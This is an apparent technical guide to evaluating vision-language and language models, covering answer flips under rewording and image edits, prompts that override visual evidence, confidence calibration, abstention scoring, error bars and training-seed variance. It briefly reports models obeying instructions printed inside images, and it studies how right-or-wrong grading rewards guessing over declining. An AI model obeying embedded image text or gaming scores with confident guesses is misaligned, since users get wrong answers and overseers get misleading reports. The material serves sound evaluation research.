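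Five of the six models in the main results changed their answer to 50–60% of the Med-HALT questions at least once, yet each model's accuracy varied by well under one percentage point. Llama 2-13B-Chat and Llama 3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 60.5% of questions and Llama 3 on 31.0%. These are old models that were often guessing, so newer ones may well change their answers less, but a stable average would still be little evidence that their individual answers are stable.

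The two kinds of error call for different remedies. In one example, about a pregnant patient with possible Lyme disease, the base Llama 3-8B named different drugs when the order of the options changed. A doctor could discover that inconsistency by asking again. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, so asking again would only have made the mistake look more certain.

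Ganesh and colleagues also tested four simple hallucination detectors, which score an answer by signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability assigned by the model to its own words. They concluded that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Across the four detectors and three benchmarks, average scores differed significantly between stable and changeable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. The detectors therefore tracked correctness some of the time, though a comparison of averages doesn't show how well they would sort individual answers. A detector with no outside source of facts can measure only the model's uncertainty, which may be low even when the answer is wrong.

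### When the question overrides the picture

Neutral rewordings miss a common failure. A model may accept a false assumption in a question even when it can recognise the image content that contradicts it. KnowHal's misleading questions test for this, but a model could also answer them wrongly because it did not recognise the object.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by asking four questions about each picture. One picture shows a baseball game with a bat but no baseball cap. The accuracy figures are for 3,000 images, with objects drawn from MSCOCO's labels.

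| Question | Qwen2-VL-7B | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bat? (present) | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Is there a statue? (absent, unrelated to the scene) | 97.9% | 85.6% |
| Is there a baseball cap? (absent, but plausible) | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| What logo is on the batter's cap? (assumes the cap exists) | 59.3% | 29.1% |

An answer to the last question counts as correct if it rejects the assumption that the object is present. When asked directly, Qwen correctly answered that the plausible object was absent in 86.8% of images, but its answers to the last question rejected the assumption in only 59.3%. So in at least 27.5% of images, its answer to the direct question was correct but its answer to the last question accepted the false assumption. For Molmo, the minimum is 32.1%.

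*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a stricter design, keeping only images whose objects the model has already counted correctly. For example, after correctly counting three waterlilies in an image, the model gets a prompt to describe the four waterlilies in it. When prompts overstated the number by one to five, LLaVA-OneVision-7B followed the false number 42.6% of the time, Qwen2-VL-7B 56.5% and Janus-Pro-7B 64.1%.

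When a picture held two to four objects, the models usually did not follow a false number in the prompt. Above four, they followed it in up to 80–90% of cases, even when it was absurd, such as fifty-nine cats for a picture of nine. They had been less confident of their correct counts for these pictures, which may be why they followed the prompt. Disabling between three and ten attention heads per model cut the rate of following the false number to 1.4%, 3.2% and 10.2%, without much effect on ordinary counting. The models therefore still had the visual information, but the prompt had been overriding it.

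A tester can add this check with little extra work by including one leading version of each question among the neutral ones. For example, if a receipt shows a total of £43, the leading version could be "Why is the total on this receipt £48?"

### Altering the image without altering the answer

The third test uses copies of an image that have been slightly cropped, shifted by a few pixels, compressed more strongly or changed in brightness. The tester asks the same question about each copy and compares the answer with the one for the original. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) counts changed answers in two ways. The instance flip rate is the share of altered copies that change the answer, and image vulnerability is the share of images for which at least one copy changes the answer.

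*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) is the broadest recent study to combine altered images with reworded questions. The researchers made 27 altered copies of each image by shifting, cropping or padding it by up to 16 pixels, shrinking it by a tenth, rotating it by 30 degrees or printing a distracting phrase across it. They used Qwen3-8B to write ten rewordings of each question and translate it into 11 languages. The main test was NaturalBench, which has 7,600 simple questions about photographs. The models ran without sampling.

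| Model | Altered copies that changed the answer | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

The last two rows come from only the first 560 images. GPT-4o's 93% is mostly due to the printed phrases, some of which were instructions such as "Answer 'No'". Obeying a printed instruction is a security problem, separate from misreading a slightly shifted photograph. Shifts alone changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of images. LLaVA-1.5, the steadiest model, shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which may almost erase a shift of a few pixels.

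The second column depends heavily on how many copies the tester makes. If each copy had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 27 copies would change it at least once for 86% of images. The measured figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 36%, so the changes were concentrated in certain images.

For that model, 67% of questions kept the same answer under every rewording, and 55% kept it under every rewording and every image change. Accuracy was 89% on that 55%, compared with 79% overall, which implies about 66% on the rest. An unstable answer is therefore a useful warning. But the stable answers still included more than a quarter of the model's errors, and no consistency test would have detected them.

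Newer models still change their answers when images are altered. Jung and colleagues took physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and made 15 versions of each picture, changing the exposure by about half a stop (a stop doubles or halves the light). They counted a flip if any version changed the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
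| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Near-ties between tokens seem to matter here too. Jung and colleagues compared outputs for original and altered images. For the two open models, 93% of the points where the chosen token changed had a gap of less than 0.3 between the two highest probabilities, compared with 11.7% of other points. The open models gave identical outputs when nothing changed, so the alterations must have caused their flips. Companies' hosted models aren't guaranteed to repeat their outputs, so part of the rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude may be ordinary variation between runs. The tester can check by also sending the unaltered image 15 times and counting how many answers change.

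Flip rates from different studies are rarely comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports a rate of only 4.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B under a strong change in brightness, less than a tenth of the 47.6% above. Its figure covers a general multiple-choice test, MMBench, and counts only right answers that became wrong. It also reports the reverse, wrong answers that became right, because the drop in accuracy is the difference between the two:

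drop in accuracy = share turned from right to wrong − share turned from wrong to right

Some image alterations change the correct answer, just as some rewordings do. Rotating an image can change the correct answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", and cropping can remove the object the question is about. Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted their questions by whether orientation mattered. Answers changed more often for questions where it did, as they should, but also changed for a considerable number where it didn't.

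### Altering the image so that the answer must change

A model that always reads a chart 10 units too high will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, because it gives the same wrong reading when the chart is restyled or its brightness is adjusted. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proposes changing the data behind the chart so that the answer must change in a known way. For instance, if the tallest bar is removed, the answer to "Which is largest?" should become the bar that was second tallest.

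The tester only needs to know how the right answer should change, not the answer itself. Suppose a model reads every bar 10 too high, so it reads a bar at 40 as 50. If the tester doubles the data, the reading should double to 100, but the model reads the new bar, at 80, as 90, which reveals the error. Adding 20 to the data would not reveal it, because the reading would rise by exactly 20, to 70. If a model instead reads every bar at one and a half times its height, doubling the data would miss the error, but adding 20 would reveal it because the reading would rise by 30.

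Khanbayov and Kurban prove the general rule. Let e be the model's error and φ the change that the edit should make to the answer. The error is invisible when the order of the two makes no difference:

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)) for the right answer a

If the edit should not change the answer, φ changes nothing, so every consistent error satisfies the equation and goes undetected. Using both an edit that should double the answer and one that should add a constant to it catches every error that multiplies the answer by a constant, adds a constant to it, or does both, at least when the tester allows no tolerance for small misreadings.

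Errors in labels are harder to catch. A model that always confuses the red and blue bars will pass a test that swaps red and blue. Moving every label along by one place works better. On 150 charts with six categories, it flagged 66 label errors, while the swap flagged 8.

In trials with three older open models, edits of this kind flagged only 53.6% of the wrong answers that a restyling test had rated as reliable. The method also needs the data used to generate the chart. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is to remove or replace the object the question is about, as in *MissingBench-Verified*.

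A developer checking a fine-tuned model should also test the original model on both kinds of edit. If fine-tuning has taught the model to answer from the question alone, its answers will change less often when the brightness changes, which looks like progress, but also less often when the object disappears.

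## Measuring confidence and the willingness to decline

Some errors pass every consistency test, so users also need a warning when an answer may be wrong. A model can warn them by stating its confidence in an answer or by declining to answer. These warnings are useful only if the model reports low confidence or declines mainly when its answer would be wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

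The confidence measure that needs the least computation is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. It takes no extra runs, but the tester needs access to the probabilities, which a hosted model may not provide. *Reliable Multimodal Models* (Petryk, 2024) warns that people sometimes mistake these scores for the chance that the answer is right. The scores measure how likely the model is to use particular words, so if "sofa" and "couch" are both correct, they split the probability and the model looks less sure than it is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that decoding settings and training on human feedback often skew these probabilities.

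The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and a model may write "90" by default. Ordinary hedging is a poor substitute for a stated number because it misses most errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of text models, found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

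A third source is agreement among several answers. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, reword a yes/no question n times and find the majority answer. They then calculate confidence in one of two ways:

agreement = answers that match the majority ÷ n

weighted agreement = sum of the probabilities of the matching answers ÷ n

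Suppose five rewordings produce four "yes" answers, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one "no". Agreement is 0.80 and weighted agreement is 3.0 ÷ 5, or 0.60. Both measures require five runs and someone or something to write the rewordings. The weighted version also requires the probabilities.

The extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. On POPE's adversarial questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.6% to 83.5% with plain agreement and 84.9% with the weighted version. On the random questions, it lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, CogVLM2, from 88.5% to 86.8% with plain agreement and 87.4% with the weighted version.

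### Calibration and separation

Once every answer has a confidence, the tester can check whether the figures match reality. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

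ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation, meaning how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Hedging in *Wrong with Confidence* scored 0.56.

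A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence does not separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right, and 110 of each model's 200 errors fall in one group of 150 difficult questions.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 99% on 850 questions, 90% on the difficult 150 | 0.18 | 0.178 | 0.75 |
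| 89% on 850 questions, 27% on the difficult 150 | 0.00 | 0.110 | 0.75 |

The first model's average confidence exactly matches its accuracy, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The second model is badly overconfident, but most of its errors are on the questions where it reports its lower confidence figure. ECE and the Brier score both rank the first model above the second.

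A developer can easily repair the second model without any training by replacing "99" with "89" and "90" with "27", which turns it into the third model. No such replacement can help the first model, because it gives the same number to every answer.

### What declining does to a score

Next, the second or third model declines the 150 questions on which it is least confident. The last column shows the result if it instead declined 150 at random.

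| | Answers all | Declines the least confident 150 | Declines 150 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 760 | 680 |
| Wrong | 200 | 90 | 170 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Score with one point off per error | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Plain accuracy falls from 80% to 76% because declined questions count as failures. Accuracy on answered questions rises to 89%, but a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest. The score in the last row gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for an error, so the model gains 110 points from the errors it avoids and loses 40 from the right answers it withholds.

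The right penalty for an error depends on how the model will be used. In this example, declining the 150 questions raises the score if the penalty is more than 40 ÷ 110, or about 0.36 of a point. With a penalty of ten points, the model scores −1.20 when it answers everything and −0.14 when it declines those 150 questions. Both scores are worse than the zero it would get by declining every question.

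Varying the confidence cut-off gives a curve of error against answer rate. Here the error is 20% when the model answers every question and 10.6% when it answers 85% of them. A developer who has fine-tuned a model should compare it with the original at the same answer rate. If the original does equally well after declining the questions it is least confident about, fine-tuning has only moved the cut-off.

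### The first tests with images

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) applied this way of scoring to questions about images. It used about 106,000 questions about photographs to test four models that predate today's large multimodal models. Its score, Effective Reliability, gives full or partial credit for a right answer, zero for declining and −c for an entirely wrong answer, where the tester chooses c.

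The team compared ways of deciding when to decline. The simplest uses the probability of the model's answer. The best was a selector, a small network trained on 86,000 separate questions to predict how accurate an answer is. It reads the model's internal representations of the image and question as well as the answer. These are the results for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models:

| How the model decides | Answer rate at 1% error | Answer rate at 10% error | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 100 |
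|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | – | – | 0.477 | −21.6 |
| Probability of its answer | 6.8% | 54.0% | 0.548 | 0.028 |
| Trained selector | 15.7% | 55.8% | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| Perfect choice | 65.7% | 77.8% | 0.700 | 0.700 |

A model that was 70% accurate overall could answer only about one question in 15 when limited to a 1% error rate on the questions it answered. Adding a selector to judge whether each answer was safe to give more than doubled that share, but made little difference when the error limit was 10%. With a selector that used only the question, the model answered just 0.02% of questions at the 1% limit, so the selector needed information from the image.

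More accurate models weren't always better at declining questions they would get wrong. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but when both used answer probability to decide whether to answer, ViLBERT could answer slightly more questions at 1% error (7.5% against 6.8%).

The study also tried recalibrating the probabilities. It left out temperature scaling, a common method, on the grounds that this method keeps answers in the same order of confidence and so can't change the curve. A more flexible method that adjusts each possible answer separately raised CLIP-ViL's answer rate at 1% error to 12.4%. These models chose from a fixed list of answers, so the figures are weak evidence about current models that write freely, but the scoring applies to both.

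### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on images can improve or worsen calibration, so developers have to measure the effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared early LLaVA and Qwen-VL models before and after visual fine-tuning, using answer probabilities as confidence. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. Calibration worsened on some data sets but improved on more.

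*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the large multimodal models it tested systematically stated too much confidence in their answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can reason with images, were better calibrated than the others. The difference was clear even on two mathematics tests where all the models had similar accuracy, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain it.

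Those two models had extensive training in reasoning, but reinforcement learning doesn't improve calibration by itself. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence costs no more than one stated with 55%. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, added two rewards to address this. One favours higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question. The other favours lower confidence when the image is damaged, for instance by noise. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over six multiple-choice tests with clean and damaged images, were:

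| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.6% | 0.330 | 0.342 |
| With the ranking reward | 65.6% | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| With the damaged-image reward | 62.0% | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| With both | 63.4% | 0.284 | 0.300 |

The model was poorly calibrated at the start. Its scores in the first row are almost exactly those of a model that is right 62.6% of the time and states 95.6% confidence on every question, which would have an ECE of 0.330 and a Brier score of 0.343. Using both rewards together improved calibration, but an ECE of 0.284 still means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 28 percentage points on average.

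The table doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training damaged calibration. Severe image damage lowered the first model's accuracy by only 1.2 points, which suggests that many questions didn't depend on fine visual detail. If so, a well-calibrated model's confidence would also have fallen little. For both Qwen models and at every level of damage, the ranking reward raised accuracy by exactly 0.030 and both ECE and the Brier score by exactly 0.010. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the ranking figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

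Training aimed directly at calibration can reduce ECE much further. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, examined VL-Calibration, a version of Qwen3-VL trained by reinforcement learning to state separate confidences in what it sees and how it reasons. The version with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of only 0.081. Yang and colleagues then asked whether the stated confidence depended on what the model had written before it. They ran three tests on the version with 4 billion parameters:

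- They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one. Confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of comparisons before the calibration training and in 82–90% after it.
- They hid the model's written reasoning from it. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose when they hid all of it.
- They looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". Confidence didn't systematically drop after them, either before or after the training.

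A model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking the particular answer. It would then state one figure for each type, much like the model that states 80% on everything. But these tests don't prove that the confidence is useless, because the model could still see the image and the question, and may have been right to ignore an inserted false description. Measuring AUROC among questions of the same type would show more directly whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

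*Refine and Align* (2025) adds a term to the supervised fine-tuning loss to minimise expected calibration error (ECE). A model can bring ECE to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, if that confidence equals its average accuracy. A developer using such a term should therefore also report separation, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

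In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training and selecting a model for its test scores does little to encourage it to decline if the tests give no credit for declining. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average under right-or-wrong grading and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average even when p is 1%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for declining.

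Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects −0.2 and should decline.

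A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered each question normally. In a second condition, each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

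| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For all four models, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered plain accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under scoring that deducts one point per error, all four models scored higher with the check.

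Putting the scoring rule in the prompt also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But larger penalties showed that the models were still overconfident. When the prompt set the penalty at three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The wider argument shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but it doesn't measure how much real guessing comes from benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations alongside it. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The other is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on human approval can reward agreeable falsehoods. If either contributes, better grading would remove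 only part of the problem.

Hu and colleagues accept that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but caution that training a model to say "I don't know" may teach it to withhold things it does know. A penalty score at least makes this loss visible, as with the 40 right answers given up in the example of 1,000 questions.

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to decline well on tests that include the scoring rule in the prompt, yet keep guessing in ordinary use. Testers can check for this by running the same questions with and without the rule.

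### Leaderboards that count declining

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, already subtracts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
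- Net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores declined ones. It runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many right answers as wrong.
- Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partly right and declined answers together.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 on its Max setting led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). At the test's launch a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

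The hallucination rate gives a very different ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranked a model with only a billion parameters first, at 1%.

A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. Suppose it answers 5% of questions correctly and 7.6% wrongly, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 7.6 ÷ 95, or 8%, but its net score is about −3. Fable's figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined about 9%, for a hallucination rate of roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Fable is far more useful than the small model, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines.

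The questions are all text, so they test factual knowledge. A high net score doesn't show that a model will decline when the last digit on a photographed gas meter is too blurred to read.

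## Deciding whether a measured gain is real

A fine-tuned model can pass every control described so far and still score higher by luck. The test may have too few questions, or several questions about each image. The training run may have been lucky, and the answer key or the judge may be wrong. One example can illustrate most of these problems. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 910 after, a gain of one percentage point.

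### Too few questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of similar questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. For accuracy p on n questions, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

This gives 0.95 points for the original model and 0.90 for the fine-tuned one. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.95² + 0.90²), or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −1.6 to +3.6 points.

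That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison goes through them one by one. Suppose the fine-tuned model fixes 30 answers that were wrong and breaks 20 that were right. With the gain written as a fraction (0.01), the paired standard error is

√(((fixed + broken) ÷ n − gain²) ÷ n) = √((0.05 − 0.0001) ÷ 1,000),

or about 0.7 points. The interval narrows to between −0.4 and +2.4 points but still includes zero, so the gain is not established. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 50 changed answers would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

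The same one-point gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Fixed | Broken | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.4 points | +0.3 to +1.7 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.7 points | −0.4 to +2.4 |
| 91 | 81 | 1.3 points | −1.6 to +3.6 |

The last row shows the result expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, so it matches the unpaired calculation. A fine-tuned model usually shares most of its errors with the original, so pairing usually helps.

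Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it is about 7.84 × (variance of the per-question differences) ÷ gain². A one-point gain with 5% of answers changing requires about 3,900 questions. Miller's example, a three-point gain between models whose scores differ more from question to question, requires 969. Many tests of image models are far smaller. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 39% has a standard error of five points.

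Running the same questions again doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B at temperature zero varied by less than half a point on every task measured, but warns against reading that figure as an error bar, since all three runs used the same items. Repeats help when a model samples its answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help little, because the uncertainty from the choice of questions remains.

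### What the 20 broken answers cost

Some users are worse off despite the net gain. The new model gets wrong 20 (2.2%) of the 900 questions that the original model got right. Someone who stopped checking a supplier's invoices because the original model read them correctly may now be copying wrong totals into the accounts. The 30 fixed answers don't help that person if they all concern other people's invoices. The tester should therefore read the 20 new errors and look for a pattern. If most of them involve handwriting, the model has become worse for people who photograph handwritten bills.

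Some of the 20 new errors may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the original model, run a second time, gets 15 questions wrong that it first got right, most of the 20 could be ordinary variation between runs. If it gets none of them wrong, the fine-tuned model probably did lose some ability.

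### How many trials a strong claim needs

A developer may want to claim that failures are rare, rather than that they have become rarer. Suppose the fine-tuned model reads the totals on 300 receipts without a mistake. A model that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of doing the same. That is just below the usual 5% cut-off, so 300 clean trials only barely rule out a failure rate of 1%, and they are still compatible with a rate of 0.9%. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3 ÷ n:

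| Claimed reliability | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials if the model never fails, and about 4,700 if it fails once. Small benchmarks can't support such claims. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, acknowledge that some of their sets have only about 100 questions, too few to separate a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time, since the second would answer all 100 correctly 37% of the time.

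These numbers apply only if the trials are independent. Three thousand questions about 300 receipts are not 3,000 independent trials, and neither are 3,000 runs on one receipt, which measure only how the model handles that receipt.

They also assume that the tester drew the inputs at random from those the model will receive in use. Accuracy on three thousand clean receipts from one supermarket is a poor guide to accuracy on crumpled ones from a taxi. Pan and colleagues point out that even a random sample may contain hardly any of the rare conditions that cause the worst failures. They recommend concentrating some tests on those conditions, for instance by injecting errors into the inputs. The failure rate in such a stress test isn't the rate in ordinary use, so the tester should report it separately.

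Finally, the evidence applies only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues call for documenting any change of model, prompt or tool and retesting the affected parts.

### Several questions about one image

Image benchmarks often include several questions about each picture. KnowHal has eight per picture, and each version of POPE has six. If a picture is blurred, a model may get every question about it wrong, so eight questions about one picture provide less information than eight questions about different pictures.

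If each image has m questions and the results for the same image have a correlation of r, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1) × r) times what it would be if the questions were independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example cover 125 images, with eight questions each, and the changes from wrong to right or right to wrong have a correlation of 0.3 within an image. The factor is √3.1, or 1.76, so the paired standard error rises from 0.7 points to about 1.2. At a correlation of 1, the test would be only as precise as one with 125 independent questions.

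Miller measured the effect on text benchmarks with real models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%, so the tester has to calculate the effect for each benchmark.

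The bootstrap is a simple way to do this. The tester draws 125 images at random from the 125 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the gain using all eight questions for each image drawn. The tester repeats both steps several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. Ahmed and colleagues bootstrapped groups of four inputs, in which one question appeared with its own image, a blank image and two wrong images. Rewordings of a question and repeated answers to it also belong in the same group as the original question. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, automates paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

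Such corrections are far from routine. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the example's standard error of 0.7 points were too small by that much, the true standard error would be between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapters. A number called the seed determines these choices. Changing only the seed produces a different model, sometimes with a very different score.

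In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned text models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training sets because accuracy would not rise. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. The usual error bar for a test of that size, 3.4 points either way, did not reveal this variation. Two runs were almost identical and the third was much worse, so the cause may be an occasional bad run rather than steady noise.

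The amount of variation differs greatly between tasks and methods:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds. The variances it reports correspond to a standard deviation of 4.3 points on one small text benchmark, RTE, and 0.3 points on a much larger one, QQP.
- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted vision-language models to find objects in images after seeing only a few examples. Across eight data sets, the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28% of the score itself.
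- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained multimodal models with 7 billion parameters on the LLaVA-665k data set. The standard deviation was only 0.1 to 1.1 points, but a programming oversight had given all three runs the same order of examples, so the full variation could be larger.

A developer needs training runs with several seeds to claim that a method improves models, because the next person to use it will get a different run. One run is enough to claim only that a particular finished model beats the original, because both models are fixed. Ahmed and colleagues note that their intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation in training. However, false abstention, where a model declines to answer a valid question, varied widely between their seeds.

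Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs two recipes would each need for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs per recipe = 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation between runs ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two recipes takes about 11 runs of each, a difference of 3.2 points about 40, and a difference of one point about 400. Comparing a recipe with the original model takes half as many runs of that recipe, because the original model's score is fixed. These figures are rough, since the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, but they show why a single run can't establish that a method adds one point when runs vary this much.

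Training several versions and reporting the best creates another false gain. If ten versions are no better than the original, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, there is a 22% chance that at least one will, assuming the tests are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends pairing the models' results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer can also choose the best version on one set of questions and measure its gain on another.

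### Wrong answer keys

More questions and training runs don't help if the answer key is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked an AI agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the others. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights, so the agent failed the task.

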